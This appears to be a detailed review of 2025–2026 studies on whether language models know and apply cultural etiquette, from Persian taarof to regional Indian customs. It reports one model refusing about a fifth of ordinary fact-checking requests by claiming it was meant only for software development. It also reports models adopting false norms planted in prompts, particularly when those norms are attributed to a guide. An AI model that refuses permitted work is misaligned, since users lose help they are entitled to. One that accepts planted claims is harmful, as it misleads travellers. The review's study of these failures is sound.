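Much of this link may come from how people answered the survey. Respondents in more developed societies distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, as the models do for every society. Norms in those societies were also closer to the international average, which makes them easier to guess without local knowledge. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both properties, the association with development shrank to between -.17 and .15 (standardised regression coefficients, which use a similar scale). It remained clearly negative for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the other two models.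 The adjustment may remove too much, because development and sharp distinctions are so closely correlated that the analysis can't fully separate them.

Another of their analyses measured how much of each society's departure from the international average the models reproduced. They reproduced more of it for Asian societies (26% to 44%, depending on the model) than for Western ones (18% to 29%), which is evidence against a simple Western advantage. A model's errors about Denmark, for example, can therefore be small even if it knows little about what makes Denmark unusual.

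### Asking in the local language

The main prompts were in English, which might have kept the models from using what they had learned from text in other languages, so the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. Errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the five-point range, and pattern accuracy rose by .04 to .12. The models' answers also differed more between societies, restoring 22% to 69% of the missing variation.

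Greater variation in a model's estimates doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's compression score doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its pattern accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Switching languages may change how a model uses the rating scale as well as the information it retrieves about a country. To test this, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Matching the language to the country brought estimates closer to the surveyed differences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude.

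Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both countries. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two, in English or in Arabic. An Algerian who asks in Arabic may get an answer that fits Arabic speakers in general.

The models were also poor at telling how norms had changed, so they could easily give users outdated advice. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with the changes measured between an older survey and the new one, using 26 societies and 120 scenarios. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini got the direction right 65% of the time, but the other three models did so only 46% to 52% of the time.

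### Is the survey a fair test?

On average, 70% of the survey's participants were students, and the mean age was 28, so they were not a representative sample of their societies. This matters for etiquette because the people one is anxious not to offend are often elderly.

The use of student respondents probably doesn't explain the low scores, though. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate the views of university students, its pattern accuracy against the students' answers was .30, compared with .28 for the ordinary prompt. The survey also agreed fairly well with nationally representative surveys on belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality, with correlations of .73 to .85 across societies. Those are broad values rather than manners, so the students' answers about particular scenarios may still be unrepresentative. Compression also persisted when the researchers changed the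 question to ask directly how appropriate a behaviour was, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100.

Tests that ask models for ratings can't show whether the models lack knowledge of a custom or fail to use it. A conversation about dinner in Hanoi might draw out details that a request for a rating doesn't. An answer that leaves out a custom is equally unhelpful to the user whether or not the model knew it.

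### What models assume when no country is named

The results so far all come from questions that named a society, which users often don't do. Eriksson and colleagues therefore ran the 150 scenarios again without naming one. The answers from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each closest to the same model's answers for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its answers for Australia, followed by the United States. The other English-speaking countries were close too.

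The models' default answers were closer to their own picture of America, which is wrong in places, than to the answers of real Americans. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched each model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. None of the models therefore had an American default, if that means the advice matches real American customs better than any other society's. An American who asks about reading in church without naming a country could get poor advice about American churches.

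*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found a similar lean using different questions, about cultural values. When the prompt didn't specify a culture, most of the eight models tested gave answers closest to those of the United States. Naming a culture moved seven of the eight closer to it, but the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Values are only loosely related to manners, however, since a guest can know that a society respects hierarchy without knowing where to sit.

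*DiSCo* tested six models, most of them small or inexpensive, on 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four valid answers, each from a different culture, drawn from 12 cultures in total. When no country was named, the models chose answers from the United Kingdom 18.2% of the time and from the United States 17.0% of the time, about twice the 8.3% each culture would get if choices were spread evenly. They chose answers from Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria 3.0% of the time each.

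The models did better when told where the user was, choosing the matching answer 43% to 57% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Adding that the user wanted something locally appropriate raised this to between 50% and 66%. But the instructions worked better for cultures the models already favoured, so the gap grew between well-represented cultures (such as the United Kingdom and South Korea) and poorly represented ones (such as Ethiopia and Assam). *DiSCo* attributes the remaining misses to the models' preferences. Some may instead be due to ignorance, since a model that can't tell which of four breakfasts is Ethiopian will often pick the wrong one even with clear instructions.

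### Why Japan?

Models favour a different country when they can choose any in the world. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions with the place left blank, such as what values shape family life there. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages, with a prompt telling each model to choose the place itself and answer briefly. Another model extracted the places from the answers, and was right about 98% of the time in a manual check of 264 answers.

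The language of the question had the most effect on which places the models referred to. On average, 66% of the answers referred to a country where that language is official, ranging from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. A question in Assamese nearly always got an answer about India. The models named a wider range of places in languages with more text on the web, with an average of 157 different places in English and 38 in Amharic.

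The models named Japan about 13,300 times, the United States about 9,500 times and India about 3,900 times, not counting mentions of a country in its own official language. Five models named Japan most often. GPT-4o mini and Command R named the United States more often than Japan, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the two equally often, so the "all" in the title is an exaggeration. These totals put the United States at a disadvantage because they leave out its mentions in English, but Japan also led in English when those were included, by 2,893 mentions to 2,028.

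This doesn't mean that a chatbot will treat a user as Japanese, because choosing a country to talk about is different from choosing whose manners to recommend. Someone asked for an example of interesting table manners might well think of Japan without ever eating that way. In a related task in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), participants had to pick a successful country and write about it. 47% of them picked an Asian country, and the models did so 57% to 100% of the time. The models seem to exaggerate a common human choice and leave out rarer ones. About 8% of people chose an African country, but only one model ever did.

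The results from *DiSCo* don't contradict this. Japan wasn't among its 12 cultures, so the models could not have chosen it.

### Where in training the preference appears

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the stage of training that produces these preferences. Using only the 1,320 English questions, they compared eight base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 in the base models to 341 after instruction tuning, while mentions of India fell from 146 to 92. The tuned models named more places in total but concentrated more heavily on a few.

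The paper describes a shift towards both Japan and the United States, but in its figures only the shift towards Japan is consistent. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. After tuning, the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned the United States less often and China much more often. In the smallest one, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310. This suggests that the developer's choices matter and that tuning doesn't push every model towards the same two countries.

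The change can be traced in more detail in the OLMo models because their developers also release an intermediate version, which has been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but not the later stages of instruction tuning. Most of the change had already happened by that point. OLMo 3 7B named Japan 35 times as a base model, 395 times after supervised fine-tuning and 478 times after the full instruction tuning. OLMo 2 7B named the United States 97, 520 and 566 times at the same stages.

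Base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them a different prompt, with worked examples. Even so, the OLMo 3 base model gave no usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions. These missing answers aren't enough to explain the jump in mentions of Japan after tuning, because mentions also rose from about 5 per 100 usable answers to 32. When the researchers tried the base models' prompt on the tuned OLMo models, Japan and the United States still featured heavily. The example answers that developers use for tuning are therefore a plausible source of the preference, though the researchers didn't check how often these mention Japan.

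### Customs within India

A user who names a country hasn't said which part of it they mean. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Common to Whom?* with INDICA, a benchmark of everyday customs in the north, south, east, west and centre of India. Five people from each region answered 611 questions on topics such as food, clothing, festivals and money. If at least four of the five agreed, their answer became the reference norm for that region. This left 515 questions with a total of 1,630 regional answers.

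For 132 of the questions, people within each of the five regions agreed on an answer, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 (39.4%). For example, the usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, clothes in the east and west, and jewellery with sweets in the centre. A chatbot that presents any one of these as the Indian custom will be wrong for most of the country.

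The 39.4% is only a rough measure of how divided India is. Five people are too few to represent a region the size of South India, which has several major languages and religions. They were also recruited through an online research platform, so villagers and people who don't speak English were probably underrepresented. The matching was strict too, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, though a guest in silk would be well dressed in either place.

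The researchers then asked eight models the same questions with the region named. Only 13.4% to 20.9% of the answers were fully correct, and 10.6% to 17.8% were wrong. The rest were partly correct, usually because they included too much. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 contained the custom plus extra material. One reference answer for western India was to avoid black on auspicious holidays, and the models added mourning periods, the new moon and particular days of the week. Some of those additions may be true for some families, so the low scores partly reflect strict marking, but a guest who asks which colour to avoid may still get a list of five.

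Models did worst on clothing and adornment, with 5% to 12.9% of answers fully correct, compared with 20.3% to 32.4% on traffic and transport. Rules about tinted car windows are the same across India, but expectations about clothes vary more and are harder to look up.

In a second test, the models were given 79 questions about India with no region mentioned and had to choose between answers from different regions. A model with no regional preference would choose each region about 20% of the time. Every model chose Central India (24.7% to 28.8%) and North India (22.4% to 26.1%) more often than that. They all chose West India (12.9% to 17.7%) and East India (13.3% to 18.9%) less often, in most cases much less. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text and the influence of Bollywood as explanations, but tested neither.

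Because the regions differ in population, a model could reasonably favor the most widespread custom over an equal share for each region when the user gives no other details. But a woman in Kolkata who asks what to give her cousin's new baby, and says only that she lives in India, is more likely to get the northern custom than her own region's.

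## Do models that know a custom give advice that follows it?

A model can describe a custom correctly when asked about it, yet leave it out of advice that depends on it. To give good advice, the model must also identify which of a country's customs matter for a particular request. In an example from *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a user wants advice about sunscreen, and the model adds a recommendation for suitable clothing only when the prompt spells out the local norms. Researchers test the same customs in several formats and compare the results to see whether a model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

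### Three customs at once

Most social occasions involve more than one custom. *CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that is also the source for NormAd-Eti. One question describes a family reunion in Kabul, where a young man who has been studying abroad wants to greet his female cousin. Under the three norms, he should use his right hand for gestures, avoid physical contact with her in front of people he doesn't know well, and not wink at her.

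Each question comes in three versions:

- **Easy:** The model picks the best of four descriptions. In one, the young man puts his right hand over his heart and smiles, which satisfies all three norms. The others each break at least one, for example by having him offer his left hand.
- **Medium:** The model judges each description separately and has to get all four right.
- **Hard:** The model writes its own advice, with no options to choose from. A small model trained for this purpose then estimates how likely it is that the advice satisfies each norm, breaks it or is neutral.

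At the hard level, each strict norm earns points as follows:

**Points = P(satisfies) − 0.5 × P(neutral) − P(breaks)**

Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much. A question's score is the average over its three norms, and the final results are rescaled to between −100 and 100. If advice clearly satisfies two strict norms and doesn't address the third, its average is (1 + 1 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5, or 50 on the final scale.

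| Model | Easy (0 to 100) | Medium (0 to 100) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 57.1 |

The hard scores use a different scale, so they can't be compared with the other two columns. Performance does drop from easy to medium, but the scoring exaggerates the drop. If its mistakes were independent, a model that judged each description correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only about 52% of the time.

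Some of the labels are also debatable. One norm for Ukraine is that there is no particular order for greeting people. In the matching question, a man at a café in Kyiv asks whether the group should greet each person in a particular order, and the benchmark marks this as inappropriate. His question is a little odd, but few people would be offended by it.

At the hard level, the models almost never recommended breaking a custom. For strict norms, the three models in the table did so about 0.5% of the time. Their advice followed the norm 66% to 70% of the time and was neutral 29% to 33% of the time, while smaller models were neutral about half the time. *CultureForest* interprets this as excessive caution, but advice also counts as neutral if it contains no clear evidence either way. Telling the young man to put his hand over his heart is good advice, but it could lose points for not mentioning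 winking. The scoring model also agreed with human labels on only 81% to 86% of answers from models it wasn't trained on.

Performance varied widely between countries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the best and worst country was 17 points at the easy level, 41 at the medium level and 80 at the hard level. The hard scale is twice as wide, so the medium and hard gaps are about the same size relative to their scales. Chance explains part of the gaps, because some countries have only about 50 questions. But the models tended to do poorly on the same countries, with correlations of .72 to .98 between their country rankings at the hard level. If one chatbot does poorly on a user's country, switching to another is therefore unlikely to help much.

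*CultureForest* reports that reasoning at length before answering brought only modest gains overall. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse at all three levels with reasoning turned on, and its score at the medium level fell from 52.8 to 49.3.

The researchers also checked which norms each model knew, counting a norm as known if the model called it true and its opposite false. Models did better at the medium level when they knew at least two of the three norms. But GPT-5.2, which knew the fewest norms of the leading models, had the highest accuracy among them. Knowing general good manners can sometimes make up for missing local knowledge. In a question about Nepal, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected reopening a price negotiation after a deal, partly because this would look like bad faith in most business cultures.

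*CultureForest* concludes that larger models are now limited mainly by how well they use what they know. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model counts as having the knowledge for a question if it knows two of the three norms. It may then answer wrongly because it doesn't know the third.

### Recognising a custom and recommending it

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests one custom at a time and varies what the model is told about it. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. People in Indonesia don't usually open gifts immediately, so the host should put the present aside for later.

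The prompt for this scenario has several versions. It may describe only the party, or add that it takes place in Indonesia. It may state the true norm, that people don't open gifts immediately, with or without naming the country. It may also name Indonesia and state the false norm that people there open gifts immediately.

Some scenarios also come with a value, a general priority that doesn't specify what to do. In a Thai scenario, a colleague has presented a project plan full of errors, and the value is avoiding offence to others. The prompt can include the value alone, with the country, or with both the country and the true norm, which makes eight conditions in all.

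Under each condition, the model chooses between two actions (here, putting the present aside or opening it) and then separately writes free-text advice. Two LLM judges decide whether the advice is fully aligned with the documented custom. The first figure in the table is the percentage of correct choices, and the second is the percentage of free-text answers judged fully aligned.

| Added to the scenario | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
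|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| True norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| True norm and country | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| True norm, country and value | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |
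| Country and false norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

The rows that include a value cover only the 3,495 scenarios that have one, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

Arif and colleagues conclude that models recognise the right behaviour far more often than they recommend it, but lucky guesses could account for most of this difference. When told the country, Llama chose the wrong action in 24.4% of the multiple-choice scenarios. If those were wrong guesses, it probably guessed right about equally often, which leaves 51.2% of scenarios where it knew the answer. That is less than the 58.2% it got right in free text. The same correction gives 67.4% for Gemma and 74.6% for Qwen, close to their free-text scores of 63.2% and 74.5%. Multiple-choice scores overstate how good a model's advice is, but this doesn't prove that models fail to use what they know.

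The answers themselves are better evidence that models sometimes don't use information they have. The researchers read 60 answers to prompts that named the country, all of which the judges had marked as partly aligned. Of these, 36 were accurate about the country but left out the behaviour in question, and another 14 offered it as one option among several. For example, when asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, although the documented norm is that free time centres on the family. When the prompt also stated a value, Gemma put visiting family first.

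### American manners by default

CultureLens also shows a default culture in models' free-text answers. When the prompt gave no cultural information, these answers were aligned 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

The researchers read 45 misaligned answers about other countries, and 44 of them recommended something specific that conflicted with the local custom. The models advised people to fill a silence in a meeting, call a colleague by their first name or treat a 15-minute delay as unprofessional. These are recognisable customs, though a user might easily mistake them for neutral advice.

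To find out which country the models defaulted to, Arif and colleagues measured how much naming each country changed a model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes from the prompt and uses to produce its answer. Naming the United States changed this state least in all three models, which suggests that their default was already close to an American setting. Countries that changed the state more also tended to gain more from being named, with correlations of .49 to .65. These results agree with the ratings from GPT-5 and other leading models in the previous section, although a correlation across countries can't show that the internal state causes the bias.

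The same default makes models less likely to accept true statements about unfamiliar customs. When told that most people point at things with their chin, Gemma responded that this was a trick question and that people use a finger. It accepted the statement when told that the conversation was in Samoa. For countries outside the English-speaking world, the models followed a true norm that conflicted with their default 88% to 92% of the time if the prompt named the country, but only 61% to 67% if it didn't. A Samoan user who describes a local habit without saying where they live may therefore be told that they are wrong.

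### False claims about a custom

Naming the country also makes models more likely to follow false claims about its customs. When the prompt named Indonesia and stated that people there open gifts immediately, models usually advised the host to open the present. Across all the scenarios, adding a false norm to the country name lowered the share of aligned free-text answers by 32 to 47 percentage points. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models chose the false custom more often than the real one. In one example, Llama correctly said that guests in Sweden may decline a second helping. When the prompt included a false claim to the contrary, it said that declining is impolite there.

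The scores make some of these answers look worse than they are. In 15 sampled answers where Qwen followed a false norm, it attributed the norm to the prompt in 12 and also described the real custom in 5. Qwen may have treated the false norm as a condition of the exercise. Llama more often presented the false custom as a fact about the country, which is much more likely to mislead someone.

To find out whether Llama and Gemma had lost access to the correct answer, the researchers switched off the models' attention to the words of the false norm and left the rest of the prompt alone. Attention is the mechanism these models use to draw on earlier words as they write. The researchers ran this test on 400 scenarios. Among those where the model had given aligned advice when told only the country, the false norm had cut the share of aligned answers to 25.5% for Llama and 17.6% for Gemma. Blocking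 attention to it raised the share to 88.9% and 85.7%.

Blocking helped much less when the model had been wrong to begin with. The share of aligned answers rose from 7.3% to 13.9% for Llama and from 7.0% to 25.8% for Gemma. The researchers couldn't run the same test on Qwen because of its design, so they overwrote its internal representation of the claim and got similar results.

These results support the view that the models still had the knowledge and didn't use it. But blocking a sentence in every layer is much like deleting it, so the return of the original answer isn't surprising. Blocking the claim in only a few layers was more informative, because it still produced most of the effect: 73% with 4 of Llama's 32 layers and 86% with 6 of Gemma's 48. The models processed true norms at the same depth, and apparently did little to check either true or false norms against their knowledge of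 the country.

What mattered more was how the prompt presented the claim. The table gives the percentage of answers that still followed the real custom:

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Stated without a source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| Described as hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Given before the country | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
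| Questioned by the user afterwards | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen seemed fairly resistant to false norms, but it accepted those from a guide as often as the other models did. This is worrying for chatbots that search the web, because they might find a mistaken travel guide. Users can protect themselves to some extent by saying that they aren't sure a claim is true.

### Training models to resist

Arif and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training the models further on example answers. One version of the training used prompts that gave only the country. Another added prompts with values, true norms and false norms, and its example answers corrected the false norms before giving advice. These are Llama's results, as percentages of aligned free-text answers:

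| Training | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| Country-only examples | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Examples with true and false norms added | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |

Training the model on more customs made it more likely to accept false ones, because it also learned to follow whatever the prompt stated. Adding examples of false norms to the training largely fixed this, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The improvement extended to eight countries left out of the training, where the three models gave aligned answers 86% to 93% of the time even when the prompt stated a false norm.

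These figures probably overstate how well the models learned to rely on their own knowledge. After the full training, Llama scored higher when given a false norm (85.4%) than when given only the country (70.1%). The false norm in this benchmark is always the opposite of the real one, so it reveals which behaviour the question is about. If a model detects that the norm may be false, it can often find the right answer by reversing it. Real misinformation, such as a traveller's mistaken belief that Indonesian hosts open gifts after dinner, gives the model a less useful clue.

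The training also made the models 5 to 7 points less likely to give aligned advice when the stated norm was true, and less willing to follow genuine requests from people in the scenarios. A model trained this way could correct an Indonesian user about their own family. When told only the country, none of the trained models gave aligned answers more than 79% of the time, so training them to resist false claims didn't fill all the gaps in their knowledge.

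### Which rules apply to everyone?

A model can also know a rule and be wrong about whom it applies to. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, collected 2,348 "specific" norms from 49 countries and 975 "universal" ones, such as the ban on torture. The universal norms come mostly from human rights treaties, medical ethics and tests of AI safety. The researchers then measured three kinds of error:

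**Inflation = specific norms treated as universal ÷ all specific norms**

**Deflation = universal norms treated as specific ÷ all universal norms**

**Displacement = specific norms attributed to the wrong country ÷ all specific norms**

Inflation would be telling a Brazilian that nobody anywhere should stand chopsticks upright in rice. Deflation would be treating the ban on torture as a local preference. Displacement would be giving a guest in Peru a rule from Mexico.

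The most common error depended on how the researchers asked the question. These are the error rates for two of the 21 models, as percentages:

| Question format | GPT-4.1: inflation | GPT-4.1: deflation | Llama 4 Maverick: inflation | Llama 4 Maverick: deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the norm as universal or specific | 3.4 | 70.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Choose from four countries, "universal" or "none of the above" | 5.4 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 18.4 |
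| Judge each of the four countries separately | 10.7 | 0.2 | 33.0 | 1.4 |

An auditor using only the first format would conclude that GPT-4.1 often treats universal protections as local customs, while one using only the last would conclude that it hardly ever does. Liang and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the answer options, since a model given a list of countries is more likely to pick one.

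The definition of an error also changes between formats. When models judge each country separately, inflation means linking a norm to any country other than its listed source. But neighbouring countries share many customs that are not universal. The benchmark lists the chopstick rule as Chinese, for instance, though people in Japan and Korea avoid the same gesture. A model that correctly links the rule to Japan would be counted as inflating it.

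The labels fit etiquette poorly. The researchers started with 4,345 norms and discarded 23.5% because too few annotators agreed with the proposed label. Many of the borderline cases concerned hospitality, religious food rules or respect for family, where people in many societies share a value but express it differently. For example, guests almost everywhere want to show appreciation for a meal, but they may do it by accepting a second helping, by refusing one at first or by leaving some food on the plate.

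Discarding these cases made etiquette look more clear-cut than it is. All 1,883 norms that the benchmark classifies as customs or etiquette are labelled "specific", so a model could do well just by separating table manners from human rights. Annotators also saw the proposed label before agreeing or disagreeing with it, which probably made agreement more likely. When two people labelled 100 norms from scratch, their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

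The prompt is also ambiguous. The benchmark defines a universal norm as one that binds everybody, but the question in the prompt is whether a norm "applies broadly across most human societies". A model might treat torture as always wrong and still answer no, because most societies may not live up to that norm.

### Are the answers harmful?

Liang and colleagues also tested the models in simulated interactions. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements, each containing one of the three errors. Each model then had to say whether the statement was culturally accurate, and GPT-5.5 judged the response as "harmful" if it accepted the error or added incorrect guidance. The share of harmful responses ranged from 29.0% for o3-mini to 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3, with 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32.5% for GPT-5.4. The range excludes Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused about a fifth of the requests, saying it was meant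 for software development.

The models wrongly accepted at most 17.1% of claims that everyone must follow a local custom. They accepted far more of the statements that presented a universal norm as local (44.3% to 86.5%) or attributed a custom to a neighbouring country (41.2% to 70.9%).

Those high rates may be due as much to the statements as to the models. If a model calls the statement "In Swedish culture, it is wrong to torture prisoners" accurate, it is right about Sweden and hasn't denied that torture is wrong elsewhere. The benchmark could still count its response as harmful if the statement was meant to imply that the norm is unique to Sweden. A custom attributed to a neighbouring country may also be followed there. The models were also checking facts, not giving advice, so the results don't show that a third to a half of their advice is harmful.

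Across the 21 models, those that labelled norms more accurately were no less likely to give harmful responses (the correlation was .09). Llama 4 Scout labelled 97.9% of the norms correctly but had a harmful-response rate of 41.5%, while GPT-4.1 labelled 77.1% correctly and had a rate of 38.3%. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowledge and behaviour. It could also mean that the two tasks measure different things, especially if a statement can be both true of a country and "harmful" to accept.

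### When the user isn't thinking about manners

The gap between knowing a custom and giving advice that follows it is clearer when the user is asking about something else. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories, and tests each one with both a direct question and a seemingly harmless question that hides the taboo. A direct question might be whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which suggests that his wife is unfaithful.

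In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9% of the direct questions correctly, but 87.0% of its answers to the hidden ones were offensive or otherwise violated a taboo. Not knowing 29% of the taboos can't explain that many violations. GPT-4o-mini did better on both, with 76.1% correct and 71.4% in violation. GPT-4o wrote the hidden questions, helped to select them and judged the answers, so the exact rates may depend on which questions it treated as traps and which answers it counted as violations.

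These violation rates are higher than the rate of under 1% in *CultureForest*, but the two benchmarks use different kinds of question. Those in *CultureForest* are about how to behave appropriately, which cues the model to consider manners, while a question that takes the green hat for granted contains no such cue. Additional training on taboos made models better at detecting them, but also more likely to flag harmless behaviour, such as giving the same hat to a Saudi man. Adding examples based on the World Values Survey reduced this side effect.

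*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests models in conversations, which give them more than one chance to notice a problem. Its 3,060 scenarios involve people from 60 countries. In each one, an AI agent suggests something that conflicts with a custom, such as buying white lilies for a Dutch colleague's graduation. The agent then asks whether the suggestion might be a problem, and finally makes a proposal that goes against values common in the person's country. GPT-4o scored how well the tested model's replies identified the conflict, showed knowledge of the custom and offered a solution, and it agreed with human annotators more than 88% of the time.

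When tested itself, GPT-4o scored higher on knowledge of customs than any other model (60.7%) but detected only 44.8% of the conflicts. GPT-4.1 scored 58.1% on knowledge and detected 69.2% of the conflicts, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 52.8% and detected 68.3%. GPT-4.1 also did best at the final step, achieving its goal without causing offence in 57.7% of conversations, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4o.

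A model can detect more conflicts than it has the knowledge to explain. Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes reach the right conclusion through another country's customs. One model lacked the knowledge that chrysanthemums suggest mourning in the Netherlands, but avoided them because they are associated with death in China. This caution is useful when choosing flowers, but it could also lead a model to apply Chinese customs to people who don't share them.

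### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

CultureLens allows a rough estimate of the share of misaligned answers in which the three small open models knew the custom. A value doesn't specify what to do, so if adding one corrects the advice, the model probably knew the custom already. In the scenarios with a value, 62.9% of Llama's free-text answers were aligned when the prompt gave only the country, and 75.9% when it also gave the value. Adding the value therefore corrected about a third of the misaligned answers (13 of 37 percentage points). The share was about a quarter for Gemma and half for Qwen.

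The estimate is imprecise. The values might reveal part of the answer, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro could see the norm when it wrote them. But values that shared no important words with the norm still helped by 7 to 11 points. The remaining errors come from missing knowledge, knowledge that the value didn't prompt the model to use, and strict marking.

The best evidence on leading models is Choi and colleagues' test of unprompted warnings. Judging by its figures, about two thirds of the problems that the ten models missed in longer requests involved customs they could recognise when asked directly. But some knowledge is missing too. The four leading models that Eriksson and colleagues questioned directly still underestimated how much societies differ.

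A reminder to consider local customs should therefore help a traveller who asks a leading chatbot to order flowers for a Dutch host, but only if the model has learned the relevant custom. The effect of false claims is harder to assess because Arif and colleagues tested them only in English and only on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They acknowledge that larger models may resist false claims more often.

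## How do models handle formality and ritual politeness?

A model can follow every local custom about food and gifts and still offend people through its wording. English speakers seldom notice this problem because they can ask a friend, a customer or a judge "Are you going?" in the same words. Korean speakers have to choose a verb ending, so "go" is *ga* to a close friend, *gayo* in everyday polite speech and *gamnida* in formal speech. Javanese speakers change the word itself, using *mangan* as the plain verb for "eat" and *dhahar* to show respect for the person eating.

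An English sentence usually doesn't contain the information a translator needs to choose the right level of formality. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between English and Japanese, systems translating into Japanese are often too casual or misuse honorifics, the word forms that express respect. Forms of address are similarly hard to choose, since using a first name can seem friendly in one office and presumptuous in another.

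The literal meaning of a polite phrase can be misleading. "I'll see what I can do" may be a way of refusing a favour, and a host who offers to pay may expect the guest to object. A model that interprets these statements literally will advise the user to keep asking about the favour and to let the host pay.

### The Persian custom of taarof

Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in Iran, in which people offer, refuse and insist to show respect. At the end of a ride, for example, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time," but he still expects his fare, and the passenger should insist on paying. Taarof also includes playing down compliments, giving the best seat to the most senior person and hesitating before asking a favour. But it isn't always appropriate. If an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting for everyone to try, a CEO who declines it may seem disrespectful.

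*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can handle taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness. Its benchmark, TaarofBench, has 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, such as gifts, payment, invitations and compliments. The researchers took the customs from 15 academic and cultural references, including the Cultural Atlas. They wrote the original scenarios, GPT-4 produced variations, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the results. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place.

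Each scenario gives a setting, two roles and an opening line, and the model replies in character. In one, two co-workers in Iran are having lunch, and the user offers the model some food. The polite response there is to decline at first. Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, replied, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some," and asked what there was, which would be fine in the United States.

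GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the documented expectation, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and 11 non-Iranians. These are the percentages of appropriate replies:

| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
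| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models (lowest to highest) | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people from outside Iran. In scenarios that called for taarof, Llama 3 scored 41.7%, Dorna (Llama 3 further trained on Persian text) 40.7% and DeepSeek V3 36.6%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also scored below Dorna. Over all 450 scenarios, DeepSeek V3 scored 56.2%, Llama 3 54.8% and the other three about 52%. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better.

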